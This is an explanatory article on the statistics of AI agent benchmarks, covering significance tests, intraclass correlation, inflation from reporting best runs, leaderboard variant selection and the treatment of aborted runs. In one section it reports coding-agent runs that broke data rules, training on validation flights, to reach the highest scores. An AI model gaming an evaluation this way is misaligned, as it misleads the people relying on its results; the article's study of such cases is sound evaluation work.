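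With only one full run per agent, McNemar's test is simpler. It ignores tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If A alone solved $n_A$ tasks and B alone solved $n_B$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose that, on 500 tasks, A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 25. A leads by 3 points, but χ² is 196/65, or 3.0, so the lead could well be luck.

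### Five runs of one task are not five tasks

Five runs on each of 100 tasks give 500 results, but these are not independent, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. The textbook formula for the standard error of a percentage assumes independence, and with 500 results it gives 2.2 points for the example agent. The correct standard error is 3.5 points for new tasks and 1.8 points for the fixed set.

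*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example for a fixed set of tasks, in which a small coding agent made four runs on each of 128 tasks. Pooling the 512 runs gives a standard error of 1.75 points. Counting only the variation within tasks lowers it to 1.01, because across two such sessions the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. The same figures give a standard error of about 3.0 points for new tasks.

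Underestimating the error for new tasks is the more dangerous mistake because it makes weak evidence look strong. In simulations modelled on three of their LeetCode results, Zhou and colleagues found that pooled 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average for new problems only 60 to 72 percent of the time. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks run 20 times each, the pooled standard error is 2.5 points, while the correct one is 7.3. More repeats shrink the pooled figure further, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

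*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a careful paper by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, mistakenly gives the pooled formula as general advice, though its own intervals are far too wide to have come from that formula. For example, GPT-4o with search scored 22.7 percent, plus or minus 8.7 points, on the easiest level of GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers with tools such as web search. That result came from 53 questions with 64 runs each, for which the pooled formula would have given a margin of 1.4 points.

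### What intraclass correlation adds

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\mu_w}$$

When ρ is 1, every run of a task ends the same way, and when it is 0, all tasks are equally hard for the agent and their results differ only by chance. For the example agent, ρ is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. Compared with a single full run, even unlimited repeats can narrow the interval for new tasks by a fraction of at most 1 − √ρ.

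To estimate ρ from $\hat p_i$, the observed success rate on task *i*, the tester needs at least two runs per task:

$$\hat\mu_w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i),\qquad \hat\sigma_b^2=s^2(\hat p)-\frac{\hat\mu_w}{m}$$

Here $s^2(\hat p)$ is the ordinary sample variance of the observed success rates. The subtraction corrects for luck, which makes those rates vary more than the true probabilities do.

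Values differ widely between agents as well as between benchmarks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated the same 50 tasks with several models, and the share of tasks whose results varied ranged from 18 percent for GPT-Sol to 46 percent for Sonnet. Those 50 tasks came from a set of 87, and in a separate set of repeats over all 87, Sonnet's share was only 25 percent, so even one agent's stability is hard to measure. In the table below, the correlations for *AgentLens*, *cua-speedrun* and *Contain, Conform, Compare* are calculated from published counts and variances.

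| Agent or model | ρ | Most that repeats can narrow the interval for new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA level (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 | 45% |
| Example agent | 0.36 | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 (*AgentLens*) | 0.37 | 39% |
| Small coding agent (*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*) | 0.66 | 19% |
| Median model on LeetCode (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.74 | 14% |
| Sonnet, 87 tasks (*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*) | 0.78 | 12% |
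| GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld (*cua-speedrun*) | 0.93 | 4% |

Mustahsan and colleagues go further and treat ρ as a measure of how consistent an agent is. They advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ also rises. Their own results show that this can be misleading. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o scored 6.6 percent with a ρ of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2 percent with a ρ of 0.63, which they interpret as a large gain in consistency. But the published figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's ρ is low because it failed nearly every task, which left little difference between tasks.

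The two papers also differ on how many runs it takes to estimate ρ. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per task, and about 32 for the hardest questions, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall is to be expected, because they leave out the subtraction in the formula above. Zhou and colleagues include it and find that two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate, with an average error of about 0.1.

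### Spending a limited budget

1. Decide whether the score should describe the benchmark's own tasks or new ones like them, and choose the smallest difference that would change a decision.

2. Run every task once before running any task twice. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when between-task variance is five times within-task variance, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 400 runs on ten tasks. If the aim is to predict performance on new tasks and more suitable ones exist, add those before repeating. Where tasks have to be written and checked, Zhou and colleagues put the best number of runs per task at $\sqrt{\mu_w c_t/(\sigma_b^2 c_r)}$, where $c_t$ is the cost of a new task and $c_r$ the cost of a run. On their problems, repeats begin to pay once a new task costs more than about 3.5 runs.

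3. Make one or two more full runs of each agent as a pilot, and estimate $\mu_w$, $\sigma_b^2$ and ρ for each agent separately. If money is too short for that, use a random half of the tasks. Run the agents side by side, so that a change in the provider's servers affects both. *Contain, Conform, Compare* does this by putting its baseline in the same job queue as every candidate.

4. Work out what the remaining money can detect. For the fixed set, rearranging the power formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about $2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. With 4,000 runs for two agents on 500 tasks, each agent gets four full runs, and at a σ of 1.5 points the tester can expect to detect a gap of 3 points but not one of 1 point. For new tasks, calculate $\sigma_d/\sqrt N$ from the pilot, subtracting the luck in the runs as before. If that alone is more than about a third of the difference that matters,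 no number of repeats will settle the question, and the money is better spent on more tasks.

5. Fix the number of full runs before looking at the totals and keep all of them. A tester who stops as soon as the favoured agent is ahead has chosen a lucky moment, and the formulas above no longer hold.

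## How reporting the best run inflates a score

When a tester makes several full runs and publishes only the highest total, that score reflects luck as well as ability. The excess over the agent's average depends on the number of runs and the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, and anyone who knows both can calculate it.

### The expected best of several runs

The inflation is easiest to calculate for two runs. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, each with standard deviation σ, then the first score minus the second has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the gap averages 2σ/√π. On average, the higher score therefore exceeds the agent's true average by σ/√π, or 0.56σ.

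For *k* runs, let Φ(*x*) be the chance that a single run scores less than *x* standard deviations above the true average μ. All *k* runs stay below that point with probability Φ(*x*)^*k*. With φ as the normal density (the bell curve), the expected score of the best run is

$$\mu+c_k\,\sigma,\qquad c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

The table gives $c_k$ and the resulting excess in percentage points for the example agent, whose σ on 100 tasks is 4.0 points.

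| Full runs | $c_k$ | Excess on 30 tasks | Excess on 100 tasks | Excess on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |

On 100 tasks, an agent with a true average of 50 percent gets about 54.7 percent from the best of five full runs. Adding more runs increases this error, even though it makes the average of the runs more accurate. The best of five is above the true average 31 times out of 32. It also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points instead of 4.0, so a tester who repeats all five runs will probably get another score near 55 percent and may take it as confirmation of the first.

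Bjarnason and colleagues made ten full runs for each of their settings, and these runs can be used to check the formula. The table shows four of the settings on SWE-bench Verified, with scores in percent.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean | σ | Predicted best of ten | Actual best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 26.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
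| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 21.4 |

The predictions for DeepSWE-preview are half a point too high, probably because its scores are lopsided. At temperature 1.0, its worst run scored 28.8 percent, 2.6 points below the mean, while its best was only 1.0 point above. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their twelve settings for normality, and only this one failed (*p* = 0.016). One failure in twelve could be chance. Still, when an agent's bad runs are further from its average than its good ones, the formula overstates the benefit of picking the best run.

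### Small benchmarks and unequal numbers of runs

The excess is proportional to σ, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Reporting the best of five runs adds 8.5 points to the example agent's score on a 30-task benchmark and 2.1 points on a 500-task one. Small benchmarks also cost less to repeat, so a developer can afford more runs on the benchmarks where each extra run inflates the score most.

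Reporting the best run distorts comparisons most when one developer has made more runs than another. Suppose two agents have the same average score and the same variation between runs, and one developer publishes a single run while the other publishes the best of ten. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so, ignoring ties, the second developer reports the higher score ten times out of eleven. Even if the second agent averages 3 points lower, with a standard deviation of 4 points for both agents, its best of ten will score higher than the other agent's single run about three times in four.

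Giving every agent the same number of runs helps, but it still favors inconsistent agents. An agent that always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks scores 50 percent in every run, so its best of five is also 50 percent. The example agent has the same average but would appear to lead by 4.7 points if both reported their best of five.

A leaderboard can produce the same effect even when every developer runs its agent only once and reports the result. Among 20 equally good agents, the leader's score will on average be 1.87σ above its true level. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median σ of 1.5 points, which would put the leader's score 2.8 points too high. The leader will probably score lower on its next run.

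Readers can correct a best-run score if they know *k* and σ. Subtracting 1.54 × 1.4 from the 26.4 percent in the table's first row gives 24.2 percent, close to the true mean of the ten runs. In practice, a developer who discloses *k* has all the scores and can publish their average instead. Readers can't make the correction when no record of the other runs remains.

### Three hundred and twelve runs of one task

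Pass-or-fail benchmarks show how high the best total can go, but luck may not be the only difference between the runs behind it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka looked at what the top runs had done in a test of coding agents. In September 2026 they gave the agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The program was trained on 100,000 flights from 2005. An agent could run up to 40 experiments and check its progress on 100,000 labelled flights from 2006. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent had seen.

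The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.7148. The main experiment combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, 312 runs in total. The table's means, standard deviations and best scores exclude runs that broke the task's data rules.

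| Harness and model | Mean AUC | σ | Best run | Rule-breaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 | 0 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 | 5 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 | 1 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 | 0 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 | 3 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 | 1 |

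On GLM-5.3 Flash, pi has the lowest mean of the three harnesses but a slightly higher best run than the other two, so ranking them by their best of 52 would put pi first.

Averaging a few runs was not much more reliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took every set of three rule-abiding runs from each harness-model pairing and compared pairings that used the same model. The pairing with the lower mean over all its runs had the higher three-run average in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, while chance would give 50 percent. They estimate that detecting the largest gap between two harnesses on the same model, 0.0053, would take about 66 runs of each. This estimate is optimistic because they chose that gap after seeing the results.

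Their smaller first study compared six harnesses on each of six models, with three runs per pairing. On four of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between one harness's best and worst runs. If all six harnesses were equally good, chance alone would produce a ratio of about 0.9.

Single runs could hide even a clear improvement. In a third study, GLM-5.3 scored an average of 0.0091 higher than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash across the same three harnesses, a gap of 7.1 standard errors. Comparing one run of each would still have favoured GLM-5.3 Flash 28 percent of the time.

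### What the highest scores contained

Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules. Five trained the program on the labelled 2006 flights that the agent was supposed to use only for checking, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. In the other five, which scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036, the program computed statistics from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, which the rules also forbade. No run had access to the hidden flights. The extra training data may have made some of the programs better predictors, but none of the ten was a valid solution to the task.

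These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gap between the highest and lowest pairing means, from 0.0098 to 0.0095. Averaging reduces the effect of a rare violation, but a best-run score may come entirely from a run with one. If someone drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the highest, the chance that it would be one of those seven is about one in five.

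Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every delivered program used its data and reading each suspicious case. They looked for two kinds of violation and concede that they could have missed other kinds. A tester who publishes a best run should inspect that run first, because a shortcut or grading error that raises scores is most likely to appear in the highest-scoring runs.

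### Choosing a program and ranking agents

Keeping the best of several attempts did help with a different task, choosing a program to use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used their runs to calculate what a company would get if it made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules and kept the program that did best on the labelled 2006 flights. On the hidden flights, the median score of programs chosen this way was 0.0081 higher than the median from a single attempt, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098. With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136.

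Much of the benefit of extra attempts was protection against a bad one. Going from one attempt to ten improved the 5th percentile result by 0.0240, but the 95th by only 0.0076. At the study's token prices, three attempts cost roughly $2 and ten cost about $8, not counting the work of checking them.

The expected-maximum formula gives a similar figure for three attempts, 0.85 × 0.0107, or about 0.009. Picking the best run inflates a benchmark score, but here it produces a real improvement because the company keeps the finished program. The program's quality is fixed when the run ends, and retraining it barely changes the score. A full run of SWE-bench Verified produces 500 attempted repairs to particular repositories, and a buyer of the agent receives none of them. The agent starts new runs for the buyer's own tasks, so the luck of the published run does not carry over.

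A few attempts can produce a good program without being nearly enough to show which agent is better at producing them. A company that plans to make three attempts and choose one may reasonably want a score for that whole procedure. That score must be calculated from data that wasn't used to make the choice and, like pass@*k*, reported with the number of attempts and their cost.

The gain from choosing the best run also depends on how closely the test data resemble the data the program will later handle. The labelled and hidden flights were both from 2006. On a million flights from 2007, choosing the best of three raised the median by only 0.0022, about a quarter of the gain on the 2006 flights. The delivered programs as a whole kept about a third of their advantage over the starting program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka specified the selection procedure after scoring the runs, and they studied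 only one task, so these gains may differ in size elsewhere.

### Unpublished variants on a leaderboard

Instead of running the same agent repeatedly, developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the one that does best. Chatbot Arena, a popular chatbot leaderboard, became the best-known case in 2025. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers had tested many private variants there and could choose which results became public. It counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, Meta made one model public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place.

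Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of those private variants, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

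LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the importance of these results. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the uncertainty intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but the overlap is equally consistent with the claim that reporting the best copy inflates scores. Intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 for each copy, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. A developer who always kept the higher of two scores would gain about 6 points by luck, and one who kept the highest of 27 would gain about 22.

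The two sides also disagreed about the paper's simulation of private testing. One passage gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants, and another as about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation, which started from real votes, found a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. By the expected-maximum formula, this implies a standard error of about 5 points per variant. Much of the disagreement about luck is therefore about how precisely the votes measure each variant.

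LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. This is a fair objection, since finding the best version of a model is a legitimate use of a test. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has an error of σ, both normal, the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

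$$c_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad\text{of which a share }\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\text{ is real.}$$

If the variants are identical, the winner's lead is entirely due to chance. If τ and σ are equal, half of the lead is due to chance and should disappear when new voters judge the winner.

Even a real lead on the leaderboard may be weak evidence of how well the publicly released model performs. In April 2025, the leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human judges (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They said they would also test the public version.

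LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. In its response, it promised to mark some scores as provisional until fresh votes arrived, and its leaderboard policy of September 2025 included such a rule. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps a score based on votes from before a model's release preliminary until enough new votes come in. A model offered early on the site must also be identical to the version released later, or Arena removes it until it can be tested again.

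The new votes deal with the luck in the original selection, but readers still cannot see how much selection took place. Developers may test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published permanently and for a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither requirement.

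On an agent benchmark, a developer can do the equivalent of collecting new votes by running the chosen version again and publishing only the new result. This removes the luck of the earlier runs, but the version may still have an advantage because it was chosen for how well it fit those particular tasks. The developer needs new tasks to remove that advantage.

### Sixty-four answers against one

A chart can show one model with a larger *k* than its rivals even when nobody has hidden a result. In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that the company's new model had scored 93.3 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The text of the announcement labelled the score "cons@64" ("consensus at 64"), which means a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem. The news article *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) reports that xAI's chart showed two Grok 3 models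 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and that OpenAI employees complained that the chart omitted o3-mini-high's score with 64 answers.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures that the chart needed.

| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Missing from xAI's chart |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
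| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one attempt each, o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok models. The vote reversed the order of xAI's two models, because it added 16 points to Grok 3 and about 9 to Grok 3 mini. The chart had no score for o3-mini-high with a 64-attempt vote, so it didn't show which model would lead under equal conditions.

The 93.3 percent differed from a best-run score because a user willing to pay for 64 answers could have obtained the same result. The mistake was comparing it with a score from a single attempt. A chart with separate columns for the two kinds of score would have avoided the dispute.

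Later xAI releases gave readers more information for judging the scores. According to Scientific American, when xAI brought its Grok 4 results to the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains two leaderboards of reasoning puzzles, the foundation tested the model independently. In August 2026, a footnote to the Grok 4.6 results table described competitors' scores as "the best of self-reported or publicly available results", as quoted in *The table was honest* on the blog Onyx Digital Intelligence. Competitors held seven of the ten top scores in that table. The rule makes it harder to accuse xAI of picking weak results for its rivals, but it still picks the highest of an unstated number of scores, and a rival with many published results has more chances of a lucky one.

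## Counting runs that stopped early or broke the rules

Testers can also raise a score by leaving out runs that never finished. An aborted run ends before the agent submits a result, perhaps because a server failed, time ran out, the model refused or someone cancelled the job. The tester can retry the run, count it as a failure or exclude it, and has the same options when an agent finishes a task by cheating. The choice should depend mainly on whether the problem was caused by the system under test, meaning the model and harness named in the result.

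Aborted runs are common enough to matter. *Accelerate Bench* has 768 scored runs for its eight agents, with three runs per task. Another 341 runs went unscored because of cancelled jobs, infrastructure errors and failures of the APIs through which a harness sends requests to models. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, reports that roughly 27 percent of the original runs were infrastructure failures.

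### Why the run ended

The system counts as the cause if the agent's own behaviour, or a safeguard its provider built in, ended the run. The table gives a default treatment for each kind of ending.

| Why the run ended | Cause | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's service or the agent's container failed | Usually outside the system | Resume or retry with the same settings, and report how often |
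| The run reached a time or token limit | The system | Grade what the agent left behind |
| The agent gave up | The system | Count as a failure |
| The model or a safety filter refused | The system | Count as a failure |
| The grader failed | Usually outside the system | Grade the saved result again |
| The tester stopped the run | Outside the system, unless a rule set in advance required it | Retry |
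| The agent broke the rules | The system | Count as a failure, and report how often |

The tester should record why a run ended separately from its grade, and preferably before grading it. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to look for technical excuses only among the failures. *When Agents Fail* (2026) records the two separately. On its SWE-bench tasks, a run can end normally even if the agent submits no change to the code, and correctness doesn't affect whether the run is valid.

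A time or token limit is part of the test, so a run that reaches it has produced a result. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8 percent of timed-out runs passed when the grader checked the work the agent had done by then. The weakest agents timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer, and excluding timed-out runs would have raised their scores the most.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, has a more generous rule. It excludes attempts interrupted by a timeout or execution failure, and retries until a run finishes uninterrupted. Suppose an agent finishes within the time limit in half of its runs, succeeds in 60 percent of the finished runs, and produces nothing useful in the unfinished ones. A user who sets the same limit gets a correct result 30 percent of the time, but retrying until a run finishes gives a score of 60 percent. The effect on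 *EverydayBench* scores depends on how many of the retries followed timeouts.

Some leniency toward timed-out runs is arguably reasonable, because a run can exceed a limit in minutes when the provider's servers are busy. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, counts a timed-out run as a failure after a person verifies that the agent was not converging on a solution. Limiting tokens or steps instead of minutes largely avoids the effect of server load.

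Crashes are harder to classify, since an agent can cause one. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of memory as the agent's failure. In *InfraBench* (2026), where agents configure and repair computer infrastructure, testers retry failures that happen during setup, before the agent starts work. After that, if the agent cuts off a machine or disables a network connection, the grader still runs and the agent fails the checks that depend on that machine or connection. If the damage stops the grader from running at all, the attempt scores zero, so an agent can't get a second chance by wrecking its environment.

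When a grader fails, the tester can normally grade the saved result again without a new run. *CRM-Agent-Bench* excludes such failures from its denominator, though all 16 of its original leaderboard runs received valid grades on all 555 tasks. The exception is again a failure that the agent caused, for example by submitting a program that never stops.

Some harnesses let an agent give up explicitly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, provides a tool for abandoning a task in some of its evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it instructs agents to use the tool only if the task is impossible, not because it is difficult. Giving up should count as a failure, but the tester should still read the agent's reason, since it may reveal a missing file or some other fault in the task. If the task is faulty, the tester should either repair it and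 rerun it for every agent or remove it for every agent.

If a score is meant to show what users get, a refusal counts as a failure, because users would be refused too. If another model then answers, the tester also has to decide which model gets the credit. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do, so the evaluator needs access to a version without the safeguard.

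A tester's decision to stop a run is the easiest kind of early stop to abuse. Someone who sees a run going badly, cancels it and starts another is choosing the better of two runs without seeing a final score. *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle several jobs at once, allows reruns only for documented infrastructure faults. A rerun must use the same task, model and configuration, and it replaces the original attempt. *Accelerate Bench* had 65 more eligible runs than it needed, and kept the three most recent for each agent and task regardless of score. Keeping the first three would be even safer, because a tester could otherwise replace an early result they dislike by making more runs. *Accelerate Bench* partly addresses this by disclosing that the timing of replacement runs depended on coverage and API availability.

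### What aborted runs do to the average

Suppose that *n* runs include *s* successes and *a* aborted runs. The score is *s*/*n* if aborted runs count as failures and *s*/(*n* − *a*) if the tester excludes them. If nobody knows how the aborted runs would have ended, the score without any aborts could lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{n}\;\le\;\text{score without aborts}\;\le\;\frac{s+a}{n}$$

The range is *a*/*n* wide, before adding the ordinary margin of error for luck in the runs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0 percent on those tasks, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8 to 71.4 percent. A reader who has task-by-task results for a rival can remove most of this uncertainty from the comparison by rescoring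 the rival on the same 477 tasks.

Whether it is better to exclude aborted runs or count them as failures depends on which runs abort. Let *p* be the true success rate, *u* the share of would-be successes that abort and *v* the share of would-be failures that abort. On average,

$$\text{aborts as failures: } p(1-u)\qquad\qquad \text{aborts excluded: } \frac{p(1-u)}{p(1-u)+(1-p)(1-v)}$$

Excluding aborted runs gives the correct score if *u* = *v*, meaning that runs that would have succeeded are aborted at the same rate as runs that would have failed. Counting aborted runs as failures is correct if *u* = 0, meaning that none of them would have succeeded.

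Suppose an agent would succeed in 500 of 1,000 runs if none aborted, but 5 percent of the would-be successes and 30 percent of the would-be failures abort. That leaves 475 successes, 350 completed failures and 175 aborted runs. Excluding the aborted runs gives a success rate of 475/825, or 57.6 percent, which is 7.6 points too high. Counting them as failures gives 47.5 percent, which is 2.5 points too low. If the same number of runs aborted at random, counting them as failures would produce the larger error.

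| Runs that abort | Counted as failures | Excluded | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of would-be successes, 30% of would-be failures | 47.5% | 57.6% | 47.5–65.0% |
| 17.5% of both | 41.3% | 50.0% | 41.3–58.8% |

A fault unrelated to the agent can still produce the pattern in the first row. Failing runs are often longer than successful ones, and a longer run is more likely to hit a server failure. If each request to the model has a 0.1 percent chance of ending the run, a run of 50 requests aborts about 5 percent of the time and a run of 350 requests about 30 percent. Excluding aborted runs can therefore distort the score even if the provider caused every abort.

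Retrying has the same weakness, because a new run is also more likely to finish if it goes well. If all the tasks are equally hard, retrying until every run finishes also gives 57.6 percent. For the example agent from earlier sections, whose tasks are half easy and half hard, retrying gives 54.9 percent and excluding unfinished runs gives 57.6 percent. Retrying inflates the score less because every task keeps its full weight, whereas excluding removes more runs of hard tasks than of easy ones.

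Resuming an interrupted run from its last saved state avoids this bias because the agent keeps the mistakes it has already made. *Accelerate Bench* did this in some cases, including the scored runs of the model Kimi K3 on 16 tasks. Not every harness can save and restore an agent's work, and a tester who has to restart runs from the beginning should publish the number of retries for each agent. If one agent needed retries on 2 percent of its runs and another on 20 percent, the second agent's score is much less trustworthy.

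### Dropouts in medicine and timeouts in algorithms

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients in a clinical trial, randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, stop treatment early. If the drug makes the sickest patients feel worse and they drop out, those who remain will look healthier than the placebo group even if the drug does nothing for them. Intention-to-treat analysis guards against this by comparing all patients in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they completed the treatment. It estimates the effect of prescribing the drug, including its side effects.

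For an agent, the corresponding denominator is every planned run. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, uses this denominator when it compares harnesses, and counts any unscored run as unsuccessful. Elsewhere it excludes runs that went unscored because of infrastructure failures, and reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received a score. The other 11 could change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point, though they could change a small experiment's rate by more if they all fell in it.

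Intention-to-treat analysis determines which patients belong in the denominator, but it does not supply outcomes that nobody measured. Researchers need a further assumption about those outcomes, such as counting every missing patient as a treatment failure. *Async-RBench* rejects the equivalent assumption for agents, which would be to score missing results as zero, and instead reports how many tasks and runs each incomplete average includes. Unlike doctors, testers can also give an agent the same task again with no memory of the first attempt.

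Computer scientists have faced the timeout problem when testing randomised algorithms, which search by making random choices and sometimes never find a solution. *Evaluating Randomized Algorithms*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains why their average running time is misleading. If testers ignore unsuccessful runs, an algorithm that makes one random guess and stops will win, because it is very fast on the rare occasions when it is right. If they treat an unfinished run as infinitely long, any algorithm with even one such run has an infinite average. If they record the time at which they stopped the run, the average depends largely on the time limit they chose.

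The textbook's remedy is to plot the share of runs that have succeeded by each point in time. In its example, each algorithm ran 1,000 times on one scheduling problem. One algorithm solved the problem within 10 steps in about half of its runs, but in only about 80 percent by the end. Another solved it within 10 steps in about 12 percent of its runs and eventually in all of them. The first has the higher success rate up to about 60 steps and the second after that, so which one to use depends on how long the user can wait.

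The same plot works for agents, with tokens in place of steps. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, made one for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting any run unfinished at a given token budget as a failure at that budget. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per run, but performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Unlike a single score at one limit, such a plot shows whether a higher limit would have changed the result.

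### How much memory the agent gets

Testers have to decide how much memory each container, an isolated software environment, may use. Anthropic learned how much this matters when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

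For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 percent without a cap. The score without a cap was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement (*p* < 0.01).

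Errors fell by 3.7 points between strict enforcement and the threefold allowance, but the change in score was within the noise (*p* = 0.40). Anthropic explains that most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. This is evidence for the pattern in the arithmetic above, and it means that excluding those runs would have inflated the score.

Above the threefold allowance, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so at least half of that gain must have come from runs that would not have ended in an infrastructure error. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run heavy test suites, which they could not do under the tighter limit. On a statistical task called bn-fit-modify, some models start by installing a standard set of data science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out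 of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

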